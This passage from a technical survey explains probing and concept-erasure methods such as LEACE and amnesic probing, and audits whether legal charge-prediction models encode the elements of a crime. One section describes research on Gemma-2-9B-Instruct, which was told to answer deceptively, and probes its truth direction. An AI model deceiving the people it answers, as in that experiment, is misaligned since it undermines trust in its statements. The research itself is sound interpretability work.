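Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy, yet removing them harmed BERT's word prediction the most. Probes detected the start of a phrase well, but BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the harm from removal was close to zero. With only six properties, a correlation would have had to be about 0.89 or more to be statistically significant, so the phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence than the correlation.

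That result applies only to one layer and one task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When BERT had to guess a hidden word from context, erasing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than random removal did.

The last column of the table is essential because deleting hundreds of directions harms a model whatever information they hold. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and removing random directions would have caused most of the damage in the first row. The evidence that BERT uses what the probe finds is clearest for the 12 parts of speech, where removing the targeted directions lowered accuracy by 32 points and removing random ones lowered it by about 4.

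The errors also fit the property that the researchers removed. With the word hidden, removing information about the 12 parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", or "say" instead of "of". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it.

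Elazar and colleagues also checked whether the removal had erased only the intended property. They attached the true label to each erased vector and retrained the output step, which should restore the original accuracy if nothing else was lost. Accuracy recovered for most properties, but for grammatical relations it returned only to 73.8%, so the removal had destroyed other information too.

### Erasing with class averages

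Later work found that dozens of rounds are unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes mean projection, which removes the difference between the average vectors of the classes. For a yes-or-no property, this difference is the direction θ of the difference-of-means probe. On gendered words, one projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as the iterative method.

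*LEACE* (2023) explains why this works. It proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. Equal averages are enough because a linear probe's average score for a class is its score for the class's average vector, so its average score is the same for every class. With a convex penalty such as cross-entropy, the average penalty over a class is at least the penalty at the average score. A probe that gives every input this average score therefore does at least as well as the original probe.

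In the earlier example, h = (y, y), with y = 1 or −1. The class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so θ points along (1, 1). Removing this one direction is enough to erase the difference between the classes, because it turns every vector into (0, 0). Removing the first probe's direction failed because it wasn't the direction along which the classes differ.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) equalises the averages while changing the vectors as little as possible. Its formula is

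r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W whitens the data, rescaling the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. Q keeps only the part that varies with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The result is the part of x to subtract. For a yes-or-no property, this part lies along a single direction.

The six sentences from the earlier example show the difference between the methods. Intent added 2 to x₁, and length raised both numbers.

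| Sentence | Intent | Original | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | yes | (4, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| C | yes | (6, 4) | (3, 4) | (5, 4) |
| D | no | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| E | no | (2, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| F | no | (4, 4) | (3, 4) | (5, 4) |

Mean projection here sets x₁ to its overall average, 3. Both methods make each intent sentence identical to the other sentence of the same length. Mean projection also removes what x₁ contained about length, while LEACE keeps it and moves every vector by just 1. Removing the logistic regression probe's direction would have worked less well than either method. It would have reduced the distance between the two groups' averages only from 2 to 1.35, so a new probe could partly recover intent.

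A linear score can help tell two groups apart even when their averages are equal, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. Suppose three intent sentences score −1, −1 and 2, and three others all score 0. Both groups average 0, but a random intent sentence scores lower than a random other sentence two times out of three, so reversing the sign of the score gives an AUC of 0.67. After an erasure, it is therefore worth checking the AUC of linear scores as well as the new probe's accuracy.

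Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT study with all three methods. Each cell gives word accuracy in per cent after targeted removal, then after random removal of the same size. Accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
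|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With iterative projection, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. For grammatical relations, it removed 779 random directions from a vector of 768 numbers, so presumably nothing was left. With the other two methods, only targeted removal did damage. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers its performance by 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original study.

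*LEACE* also reports that erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Random erasure left the loss at 0.69. An older method of erasing the same information raised it to 3.24, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

Even LEACE probably overstates the effect in some models. It raised Pythia 12B's loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 obtained by predicting each token from its overall frequency. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use those frequencies. Some of the increase may occur because later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training.

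### Damage to a model that never used the property

A random control cannot show whether an erasure systematically removes the wrong information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that using probes makes this error likely whenever the property is correlated with the model's task.

Suppose one number in a vector encodes gender and another encodes profession, and a probe has to predict gender. The first number alone would give perfect accuracy. But a typical linear classifier is also trained to keep its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If profession correlates with gender among those examples, tilting the boundary towards profession increases that distance. The probe then gives profession some weight, so removing the probe's direction also damages the information about profession.

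To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on control datasets like those of Ravichander and colleagues, so that the classifiers had no reason to use the property. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Erasing a property that a classifier ignores should not affect its performance. Yet whenever negation was correlated with contradiction in the data used for the erasure, iterative projection eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

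Stopping early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task with a correlation of 0.8 on the paper's scale, the classifier depended more on the unwanted property after about seven steps of the procedure than it had at the start. This happened because the projections had mixed the two kinds of information.

LEACE, which Kumar and colleagues did not test, can also give misleading results when features are correlated. Let z = 1 for intent and −1 for no intent, and let c = 1 for one charge and −1 for another. If c and z agree in 80% of cases, c averages 0.6 in the intent cases and −0.6 in the others. LEACE makes the class averages equal, so it has to change c, even if the model never uses z. The researcher can avoid this by fitting the erasure on data in which intent is equally common under every charge.

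### What a larger erasure costs

Jiang replaced single-direction removal with iterative projection and compared it with random subspaces of the same size. He measured the relative loss,

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance),

so a fall from 98% to 64% on a yes-or-no task is 34/48, or 0.71. On the odd-ones task and a task about reordering three objects, the small networks lost 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten cases, while random removal cost at most 0.04. The earlier near-zero results had come from the method.

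Two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on the odd-ones task, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, lost 0.71 and 0.89 after the erasure. They lost less than 0.03 after a random removal of equal size. The erasure was incomplete, since new probes still scored about 54% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds. The losses also varied widely between training runs.

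These are strong results, but the erased property was the answer the models had to give, and a model must need its answer somewhere near the output. It is harder to tell whether a model needs a property such as intent, which is at most a step towards the answer.

The comparison was less clear on the bracket task. Removing 256 random directions from Pythia's 768 already lowered its relative accuracy by 0.42, while the targeted removal lowered it by 0.92. In the small networks, removing 100 of 128 directions did not erase the property, so Jiang made the comparison there with 32 directions, where random removal does less harm.

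### A protocol for erasure

Taken together, these studies suggest the following steps.

1. Probe and intervene on exactly the same vectors. Some software returns the last layer's vectors after a final rescaling, while the intervention changes them before it.
2. Fit the erasure on data in which the property is equally common for each of the model's outputs.
3. Fit a new probe to the erased vectors and test it on held-out examples. If it still beats chance, report by how much.
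4. Run the rest of the model from the erased vectors and measure the relative loss on its own task.
5. Repeat step 4 with several random subspaces of the same dimension.
6. Add the true labels back and retrain the output step, to see whether they restore the accuracy.
7. Apply the same erasure procedure to a model trained on a control dataset, which should lose nothing.

The original model very probably uses the property if the new probe performs at chance, the targeted intervention lowers the model's performance far more than the random one, and the control model is unharmed. If the new probe still works and the model's performance doesn't drop, the test is inconclusive.

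Researchers can also score the intervention itself. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) combines completeness C, which is how fully the intervention changes the target property, with S, which is how little it changes other properties:

reliability = 2CS / (C + S).

The paper calls S selectivity, but this is unrelated to control tasks. Leaving the vectors unchanged gives S = 1 and C = 0, so the reliability is zero. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same measures to compare four interventions.

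Every method here removes only what linear probes can decode, but the layers that follow are non-linear. A model whose performance doesn't drop after the removal may therefore still use the property in another form. In the BERT study, Elazar and colleagues erased information about the 12 parts of speech at one of the first seven layers and then probed the layers after it. The probes' accuracy was only 6 to 13 points lower than usual, so later layers had recovered most of the information. Erasing the property at every layer prevents this recovery, but the model may still use information that is encoded non-linearly. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can block every non-linear probe without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose.

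### Readable in one place, influential in another

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with interventions in a transformer that counts the shapes in an image. The model divides the image into patches, each with its own vector, and takes its answer from a separate classification token. They used activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of the model into another, instead of erasing anything.

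One experiment used an image with two shapes and a copy with the second shape removed. In the middle layers, moving the first shape's vector from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. The first shape was the same in both images, so its vector evidently contained something about the total, although linear probes could decode the count from such vectors only weakly.

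| Vector | Linear probe for the count | Effect of swapping the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, middle layers | weak | changes the answer |
| Shape, final layers | above 90% | none |
| Classification token, middle layers | above 90% | none |
| Classification token, final layers | above 90% | changes the answer |

The model's design partly explains the second row. The answer comes from the classification token, so once the model has stopped copying information into that token, the other vectors can't affect it. Huang and Chang suggest that the classification token has no effect in the middle layers because attention is still writing new information into it. Patching also replaces the whole vector, so it tests the effect of everything in the vector, not just the count. With three or four shapes, patching often moved the answer towards the right total without reaching it, which fits the weak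 probe scores. Still, a researcher who chose a layer for its probe accuracy would have chosen the wrong one.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch within a single probe. They took Bürger and colleagues' truth direction t_G in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a model that they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few active features, split the activations into 16,384 possible features:

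h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, so w · h ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + …,

where f is how active a feature is, d is its direction, and w is the probe's direction. They ranked the features by the size of w · d and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Of the top 100 features in each ranking, only 12 were the same.

Removing groups of 16 features high in both rankings changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features high only in the probe's ranking and 1% for random features. Removing a larger group of 54 shared features changed 27%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where removing them changed 12% and 9% of the answers, respectively.

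Removing the whole direction t_G changed 18% of the answers, so the model does use what the probe found, despite what the title suggests. The mismatch is in the individual features that make up the direction. A feature can point in nearly the same direction as the probe but rarely be active, so its contribution to the probe's score, f(w · d), is almost always close to zero. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by this contribution, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers. Probe weights are therefore a poor guide to what matters in the model unless we also know how active each feature is.

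Removing the features did not make the model honest either. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed from "False" to "True", and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The features push the model towards saying "True", which is different from making it report what is true.

### Three criteria for a representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for when activations represent a property rather than merely vary with it. The evidence in the right-hand column comes from the tests described so far.

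| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | the activations carry information about the property | a probe that beats its baselines, control task and surface classifier on new data |
| Use | the system uses that information to perform its task | a loss after erasure that random removal and a control model do not share |
| Misrepresentation | the activations can get the property wrong | inputs on which they encode the wrong value and the model errs to match |

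The third criterion is that a representation must be able to be wrong, as a map can be. This separates representations from mere traces, such as a wet street, which carries information about rain but isn't mistaken if a burst pipe wetted it. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding includes the criterion because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure.

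The verb study nearly meets all three. Probes on the second layer's hidden state predicted the verb's grammatical number with 90% accuracy when the model chose the right verb, and with 62% accuracy when it chose the wrong one. In the sentences the model got wrong, the number was already badly encoded around the subject, and correcting the encoding there fixed some of the later errors.

Not everyone accepts the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves, so a test for representation can omit misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the criterion redundant for identifying beliefs. It still seems worth keeping as a practical test. If a charge-prediction model uses intent, its wrong charges should often follow a wrong encoding of intent, and correcting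 the encoding should correct some of the charges.

None of the three criteria asks whether training produced the encoding, which needs a separate comparison with an untrained network or a base model.

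## Worked example: do legal models identify the elements of a crime?

A charge-prediction model reads a description of the facts of a criminal case and chooses a charge, such as theft or fraud. By 2022, the best models for Chinese cases chose correctly about nine times in ten. A court has to check a fixed list of legal requirements before it convicts, but a model could reach the same charge by recognizing familiar phrases. *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a probe to test whether such models identify these requirements, and also changed the facts of cases to see how the models responded. The probe results were encouraging, but the models' responses to the changed cases were not.

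### Four elements and five models

Nearly all criminal judges in China use the four-elements theory, which allows a conviction only if the case satisfies all four elements of the offence.

| Element | What it covers | In theft |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | the person or organisation that committed the offence and can bear responsibility | anyone aged 16 or over |
| Object | the person, thing or interest that the law protects | public or private property |
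| Conduct | the harmful behaviour | stealing a large amount, or stealing repeatedly |
| Mental state | intent or negligence | intent, with the aim of unlawful possession |

An and colleagues illustrate the theory with a bus passenger who picks up a wallet that has slipped from a neighbour's pocket. The passenger gets off to return it but can't find the owner, and the police arrest the passenger for theft. The passenger never meant to keep the wallet, so the mental element is missing and there is no crime.

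The researchers tested five models. Three of them, BiLSTM, TopJudge and FewShot, were older designs without a pretrained language model. BiLSTM is a recurrent network, TopJudge also predicts the law article and the prison term, and FewShot also predicts ten legal attributes chosen by its designers. The other two were BERT and Lawformer, a transformer pretrained on Chinese legal cases. The researchers trained all five on CAIL, a public collection of Chinese criminal cases. CAIL contains no innocent defendants, so they added 462 innocent cases that two law students had selected from published decisions not to prosecute. On the combined test set, the older models were right 82 to 83% of the time, BERT 90.4% and Lawformer 91.0%.

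### What the probe found

Two law graduate students read 685 cases and labelled each sentence with the elements it related to, if any. The cases covered seven charges that are hard to tell apart, including robbery, corruption and negligent homicide. The students' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.64. They labelled 2,254 sentences as conduct, 1,161 as mental state, 1,110 as object and 805 as subject, and some sentences received several labels. Another 4,585 sentences related to no element.

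An and colleagues froze each model, averaged the token vectors in each sentence, and trained a linear probe to predict the labels. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four. For comparison, they also probed ELMo and versions of BERT and Lawformer that had not been trained on charges. The table gives F1 in per cent for three of the seven charges. The guessing baseline assigns labels at random in proportion to how common they are.

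| Source of the vectors | Traffic accident | Negligent homicide | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 19.3 | 22.3 | 25.5 |
| TopJudge | 72.9 | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| BiLSTM | 84.7 | 68.8 | 62.8 |
| BERT, trained on charges | 84.9 | 69.1 | 62.0 |
| Lawformer, trained on charges | 83.8 | 69.5 | 66.0 |
| Base BERT | 85.8 | 70.1 | 67.0 |
| Base Lawformer | 85.9 | 70.3 | 66.9 |

Every model beat random guessing by a wide margin on every charge. An and colleagues concluded that the charge-prediction models "have learned the skill of identifying criminal elements". In their terms, the models satisfy the "selective principle", which is unrelated to selectivity in control tasks.

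### What the models did when the facts changed

A model that identifies the elements of a crime should choose a different charge when one of them changes. Under Chinese law, forcible seizure becomes robbery if the offender carries a weapon, because the weapon coerces the victim. Theft becomes robbery if the thief uses violence. Causing a death by careless driving is a traffic offence on a public road but negligent homicide on a road closed to public traffic.

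For each of these three rules, An and colleagues took 200 cases and added a phrase that should change the charge. They used one common phrase and one uncommon phrase per rule. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model still predicted the original charge, so lower is better.

| Model | Seizure, with a knife | Seizure, with a baton | Theft, with a switchblade | Theft, with pepper spray | Accident, closed road | Accident, sewer repairs |
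|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopJudge | 45.5 | 73.5 | 36.0 | 63.5 | 89.5 | 87.5 |
| FewShot | 91.0 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 87.5 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| BiLSTM | 83.0 | 82.5 | 47.0 | 77.5 | 89.5 | 92.0 |
| BERT | 14.5 | 88.0 | 26.0 | 88.0 | 79.5 | 96.0 |
| Lawformer | 48.0 | 84.0 | 33.5 | 59.5 | 97.5 | 98.0 |

BERT kept the old charge in only 14.5% of cases when the description mentioned a knife, but in 88.0% when it mentioned a baton, although the same legal rule applies. An and colleagues infer that the models have memorized common textual patterns and have not learned the rule. The gap might arise because a baton is a less obvious weapon than a knife, but BERT showed almost the same gap between the switchblade and the pepper spray, where the thief attacks someone in both versions. The researchers do not report how lawyers would charge the altered cases. In the road cases, all five models usually kept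 the old charge even when the description used the common phrase.

The other behavioural test removed every sentence about one element. A model that follows the theory should predict innocence unless there is evidence for all four elements. Lawformer still predicted the same charge in 92% of cases after losing the sentences about the subject, 88% for mental state, 84% for object and 71% for conduct. BERT's figures were within two points. Both models assigned a higher probability to innocence after the deletions, but rarely by enough to change the prediction.

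This test is weaker than the one with the weapons. If a description doesn't mention the defendant's age, a reader might reasonably assume the defendant is an adult. Removing conduct also deletes more text than removing the subject, about 3.3 sentences per case compared with 1.2, and the researchers do not report what happens when they remove the same number of other sentences. The models also had few innocent cases to learn from, since only half of the 462 were in the training set.

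In a later study, *Beyond Guilt*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) changed the facts of real cases so that the defendant was innocent. In a case of illegal logging, for example, they reduced the volume of felled timber to 3 cubic metres, below the 10 that the offence requires. On a dataset in which half the defendants were innocent, the best specialised legal model had an F1 below 0.3. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023) describes a similar problem in ChatGPT. When asked whether a defendant was guilty of each of several candidate charges, it accepted 94% of the correct charges, but only 27% of the charges it accepted were correct.

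More capable models do better, but they still score lower at recognizing innocence than at choosing a charge. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors on whether to bring a case to trial. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 0.84, averaged over charges, on an ordinary charge-prediction test. Its average F1 on the prosecutors' decisions was 0.72, and it scored 0.56 on cases they dropped because the suspect was not guilty. The best of the seven models scored 0.61 on those cases. Chinese courts have acquitted fewer than one defendant in 1,000 in public prosecutions since 2010, so court records contain very few innocent defendants for a model to learn from.

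### Is the information in the representation?

The probe's scores probably reflect information in the vectors, but random guessing is too easy a baseline. In the robbery cases, 435 of the 882 element labels are for conduct. If the score counts only the four elements, a rule that labels every sentence as conduct would have an F1 of 36 to 44%, depending on how many sentences have several labels. The probe on BERT scored 60.0%, which is 33 points above random guessing (26.9%) but would be only 16 to 24 points above this rule.

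An and colleagues did not run a control task with shuffled labels, and they do not state whether they kept all sentences from a case in the same fold. Splitting cases across folds may matter less here than in other datasets, because a typical case contains sentences on all four elements, so recognising the case would do little to help a probe classify any one sentence.

The study also lacks a human ceiling for the probe's scores. Scoring one student's labels against the other's with the same F1 measure would have provided one. If the students reached only 70%, a probe at 67% would be doing about as well as a person, and the low scores on corruption would reflect how hard the labels are to assign.

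### Did predicting charges put it there?

Base BERT and base Lawformer, which had not been trained to predict charges, scored higher than their charge-trained versions on all seven charges, by up to 5.5 points. Training these two models to predict charges therefore did not make the elements easier to decode, and may have made them slightly harder to decode.

An and colleagues were surprised by this and explain it by the meaning of ordinary words. Anyone who understands a phrase about a car crash can connect it with the conduct in a traffic accident, without knowing any law. The explanation is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the charge-prediction models learned a skill. If a BERT trained to predict charges has kept most of what the base model already encoded, it did not learn that information from the charges.

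The question is open for the three older models because they have no pretrained version to compare with. BiLSTM scored 84.7% on traffic accidents, almost as much as BERT. Its training on charges could explain that score, but Conneau and colleagues found that random recurrent layers on top of word vectors can also score well on probing tasks. Probing an untrained copy of each model would have shown how much the training added.

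### Does the probe read the skill?

An and colleagues compared the errors made with charge-trained and base models, and they attribute the drop in scores after charge training to shortcuts. The conduct element of misappropriation of funds, for example, covers an employee who takes the employer's money, keeps it for more than three months and has not returned it when the investigation begins. Most descriptions of the offence therefore mention that the defendant did not pay the money back. But a sentence about failing to repay after the investigation began describes no element, because the crime was already complete. The probe on the charge-trained Lawformer still labelled one such sentence as conduct.

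If charge training teaches a model to associate certain phrases with elements whatever the context, the probe should produce more false alarms, which lower precision. On average, the published scores fit this prediction. Compared with the base model, precision fell by about five points and recall by about two for BERT, and by 3.4 and 1.6 points for Lawformer. But recall fell more than precision for Lawformer on three of the seven charges. Charge training may also have discarded information that the task didn't need, which would lower the probe's score even if the model had learned no such shortcut.

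Two other papers give some independent support to the shortcut explanation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction* reports that BERT's accuracy at predicting charges rose from 68% to 89% with a larger training set of about 10,000 cases, and attributes part of what it learned to superficial features. The rise alone could equally come from BERT learning some law. *From Graph to Word Bag* (2024) improves the prediction of easily confused charges by giving a model a list of words associated with the elements. If such lists help, much of the distinction between these charges must lie in the wording, so the obvious baseline for the probe is a classifier that sees only words, which An and colleagues did not run.

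Even a probe that beat a word baseline would not show that the model can tell whether the facts satisfy an element, because the labels record only which element a sentence is *about*. "He meant to keep the wallet" and "He meant to return the wallet" both concern the mental state, but only the first satisfies that element of theft. The 685 cases all come from the collection of guilty defendants, so they contain hardly any examples of facts that fail to satisfy an element.

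That gap also helps explain how BERT could do well on the probe but badly on the baton example. Recognising that a phrase describes conduct is easier than working out which offence that conduct amounts to.

### Do the models use it?

An and colleagues treat a high probe score as a sign that the network relies on the information. Erasing the information from the activations would test this assumption, but they didn't do that. Their changes to the text show how the models respond to facts, but they don't show why. A model might ignore the baton because it failed to encode the weapon, or because it encoded the weapon but didn't use it.

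| Claim | What the study did | What it left out | How the claim stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is present | compared a linear probe with random guessing | control task, constant-answer baseline, a stated split by case | probably true |
| Training put it there | probed base BERT and base Lawformer | untrained copies of the models | charge training added nothing detectable to BERT or Lawformer; open for the other three |
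| It is the skill | compared the probes' errors | word baseline, contrast pairs, cases that fail an element | unsupported, with some evidence of shortcuts |
| The model uses it | changed the text of the cases | erasure | untested |

The researchers are more cautious at the end of the paper, where they warn that meeting the selective principle on their dataset does not mean that the models conform to the four-elements theory, and that the models could not replace judges. They also note that they could find only a limited number of innocent cases. They conclude, based on the behavioural tests, that most of the models are not trustworthy enough. The audit weakens this conclusion less than it weakens the claim about a learned skill.

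### Twenty-six factors in trade-secret disputes

Zhang and Ashley did include a word baseline in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (October 2026). They probed three small language models for the 26 factors of CATO, a classic system for modelling arguments about trade secrets. For example, it helps the plaintiff to have taken security measures, and it helps the defendant if competitors already knew the information.

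Real cases usually combine several factors, so the researchers had a language model write short passages that each express one. A second model checked the labels, and a third settled disagreements. This gave 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without. Human review confirmed the labels for 217 of 220 passages. The researchers averaged the activations over each passage and trained a logistic regression for each factor, using about half the passages for training and half for testing.

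The AUC was between 0.998 and 1.000 for every factor in every model, but a classifier based on TF-IDF counts of words and word pairs was also nearly perfect. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that their result therefore doesn't separate the factors from the wording that expresses them. They also chose the best of three layers for each factor on the test set. This is a much less serious problem, because with only three layers and scores this close to 1, the choice can hardly have inflated the results much.

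The second experiment shows more clearly that a feature can score well without distinguishing between related factors. It used sparse autoencoders to look for single features that predict a factor. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best predictor of two factors: that someone *could* discover the information by reverse engineering, and that the defendant *did* so. Its AUC was above 0.95 for both. The difference matters a great deal in law, but it barely affects the AUC, because passages about the mere possibility make up only about 3.5% of the negative examples for the second factor. A detector that responds to any mention of reverse engineering would rank a positive example above one of these passages only half the time, but could still reach an AUC of about 1 − 0.035/2, or 0.98.

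The probes on the full activations scored at least 0.998, so they must distinguish the two factors fairly well. The word classifier evidently does too, perhaps because the passages use phrases such as "could be" for one factor and "was" for the other. Zhang and Ashley recommend testing on passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording similar, such as one in which someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures. They also suggest suppressing or amplifying features to see whether the model's answers depend on them. All three models were base models, and the study included no untrained copies, so it doesn't show where the encoding came from.

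### Erasing legal concepts

Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, ran the test that the other two studies lack. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on legal text, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the European Convention on Human Rights, the model had to predict whether the court found a violation, rejected a claimed violation, or received no claim. It identified only 87 of the 842 rejected claims.

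The researchers then erased 27 legal concepts from the model's last layer, one at a time, using a method that removes what a linear classifier can detect. Seven were types of legal argument, and the other 20 concerned the right to a fair trial, such as access to a court and the chance to examine witnesses. They report that erasure lowered F1 by at most 0.26, which they found statistically insignificant, and conclude that the model does not depend on these concepts.

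The table gives the F1 scores on the test set. F1 runs from 0 to 1 here, so a fall of 0.26 is 26 percentage points.

| Erased concept | Violation found | Claim rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Any of the 7 argument types | 0.29–0.30 | 0.13–0.20 |
| Any of the 20 fair-trial concepts | 0.19–0.42 | 0.37–0.43 |

The fall from 0.39 to 0.13 occurs only with the argument types and is almost the same whichever type the researchers erased. On the development set, erasing an argument type instead appears to raise F1 from 0.13 to between 0.40 and 0.50. The most likely explanation is that the two groups of concepts come from different sets of cases and that the "None" row belongs to the fair-trial cases. The 0.26 drop would then come from comparing two different test sets, not from erasure.

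Among the fair-trial concepts, where the comparison seems to be like for like, the largest fall was from 0.35 to 0.19, after the concept about examining witnesses was erased. There was no such fall on the development set. The test set is also tiny, apparently 32 cases, since all the published accuracies for these concepts are multiples of 1/32.

The erasure result doesn't show that the model ignores legal concepts. Before the erasure, the probes had an F1 of zero on the test set for 11 of the 20 fair-trial concepts, and erasing a direction that never detected a concept can't show whether the model uses it. The experiment is inconclusive for most of the 27 concepts. Testing them would first require enough labelled cases for a probe to detect them.

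Evidence that doesn't depend on probes also suggests that such models reason differently from judges. Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured which paragraphs most affected the model's predictions, and found almost no correlation with the paragraphs that the court cited in its reasoning. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, estimated how much each past case in the training data influenced a prediction, and compared this with the precedents that judges relied on. The highest rank correlation between the two was 0.18, and better predictions were not associated with closer agreement.

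### A design for a current model

A new study could settle the question for a model whose weights are public, such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which averaged an F1 of 0.74 in Lu and colleagues' charge-prediction test. Outsiders cannot read the activations of the leading commercial models. The study should focus on one element. Intent is a good choice because Chinese law has several offences that differ mainly in whether the defendant meant to cause the harm.

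| Harm | With intent | With negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | intentional homicide | negligent homicide |
| Serious injury | intentional injury | negligent injury |
| Fire | arson | negligent fire-setting |

The label should record whether the defendant intended the harm, not just whether a sentence discusses intent. Lawyers would write contrast pairs of case descriptions. One might contain "He meant to frighten her, not to kill her" and the other "He meant to kill her, not to frighten her". Both sentences contain the same words and the same pairs of neighbouring words, so a classifier that uses only these would do no better than chance. With 400 test pairs, chance accuracy would be 50%, give or take 2.5 percentage points, so a probe at 60% would be clearly better than chance.

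Zhang and colleagues' method of editing real cases could supply many more pairs, but the editing may leave artificial cues. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested a model trained on such edited innocent cases. It predicted a guilty verdict in 82.93% of real acquittals, which they attribute to these cues. The acquittals came from South Korea and the training cases from China, which may explain some of the failure. But the model also predicted guilty verdicts for 47.60% of innocent defendants in a second set of edited Chinese cases. A simple precaution is to have the same editor rewrite both cases in every pair, so that traces of editing appear equally often with and without intent.

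The researchers should keep each case and its edited versions in the same part of the data, and use some phrasings only in the test. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a study of whether language models represent what a speaker intends, takes several necessary precautions. It matches the wording of its examples, tests probes on phrasings left out of training, and compares the probes with a classifier that uses only the words. The legal version should include rare weapons and unusual methods as well as knives, because BERT failed on the less common cases.

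A second test would use real decisions to compare dropped cases in which the suspect lacked intent with those in which the suspect acted in self-defence or was too young. All these suspects are innocent and prosecutors wrote all the descriptions, so neither the outcome nor the source would distinguish the groups. Comparing dropped cases with convictions would be a mistake, because courts and prosecutors write differently. Lu and colleagues' records include the prosecutors' reasoning, which lawyers could use to label the grounds for dropping each case without showing it to the model.

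To find out what training on charges contributes, the researchers would probe four copies of the network with the same labelled pairs: one with random weights, the base model, one trained to predict all six charges, and one trained only on the three intentional charges. The cases used to train the last copy serve as a control dataset because intent never varies in them.

The same six charges make erasure more informative. With equal numbers of cases in every cell of the table, intent is equally common for each kind of harm, so erasing intent with a transformation fitted to these cases should not remove information about the harm. The researchers would apply LEACE at each layer in turn and check the results with a new probe and random removals.

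| Measurement | Result expected if charge training taught the skill | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on new pairs and phrasings | well above 50%, with the word classifier at 50% | close to 50%, or high only on familiar phrasings |
| Copy trained on six charges, compared with the base model | easier to decode after training | no difference |
| Copy trained on three charges, compared with six | harder to decode with three | no difference |
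| Erasing intent from the six-charge copy | confuses arson with negligent fire-setting, but still recognises a fire | no change in the charges |
| Erasing intent from the three-charge copy | no change | a similar loss, which would mean that the erasure damages something else |
| Cases in which the model chooses the wrong charge | the probe often reads the wrong intent too, and correcting the encoding corrects some charges | the errors are unrelated to the probe's reading |

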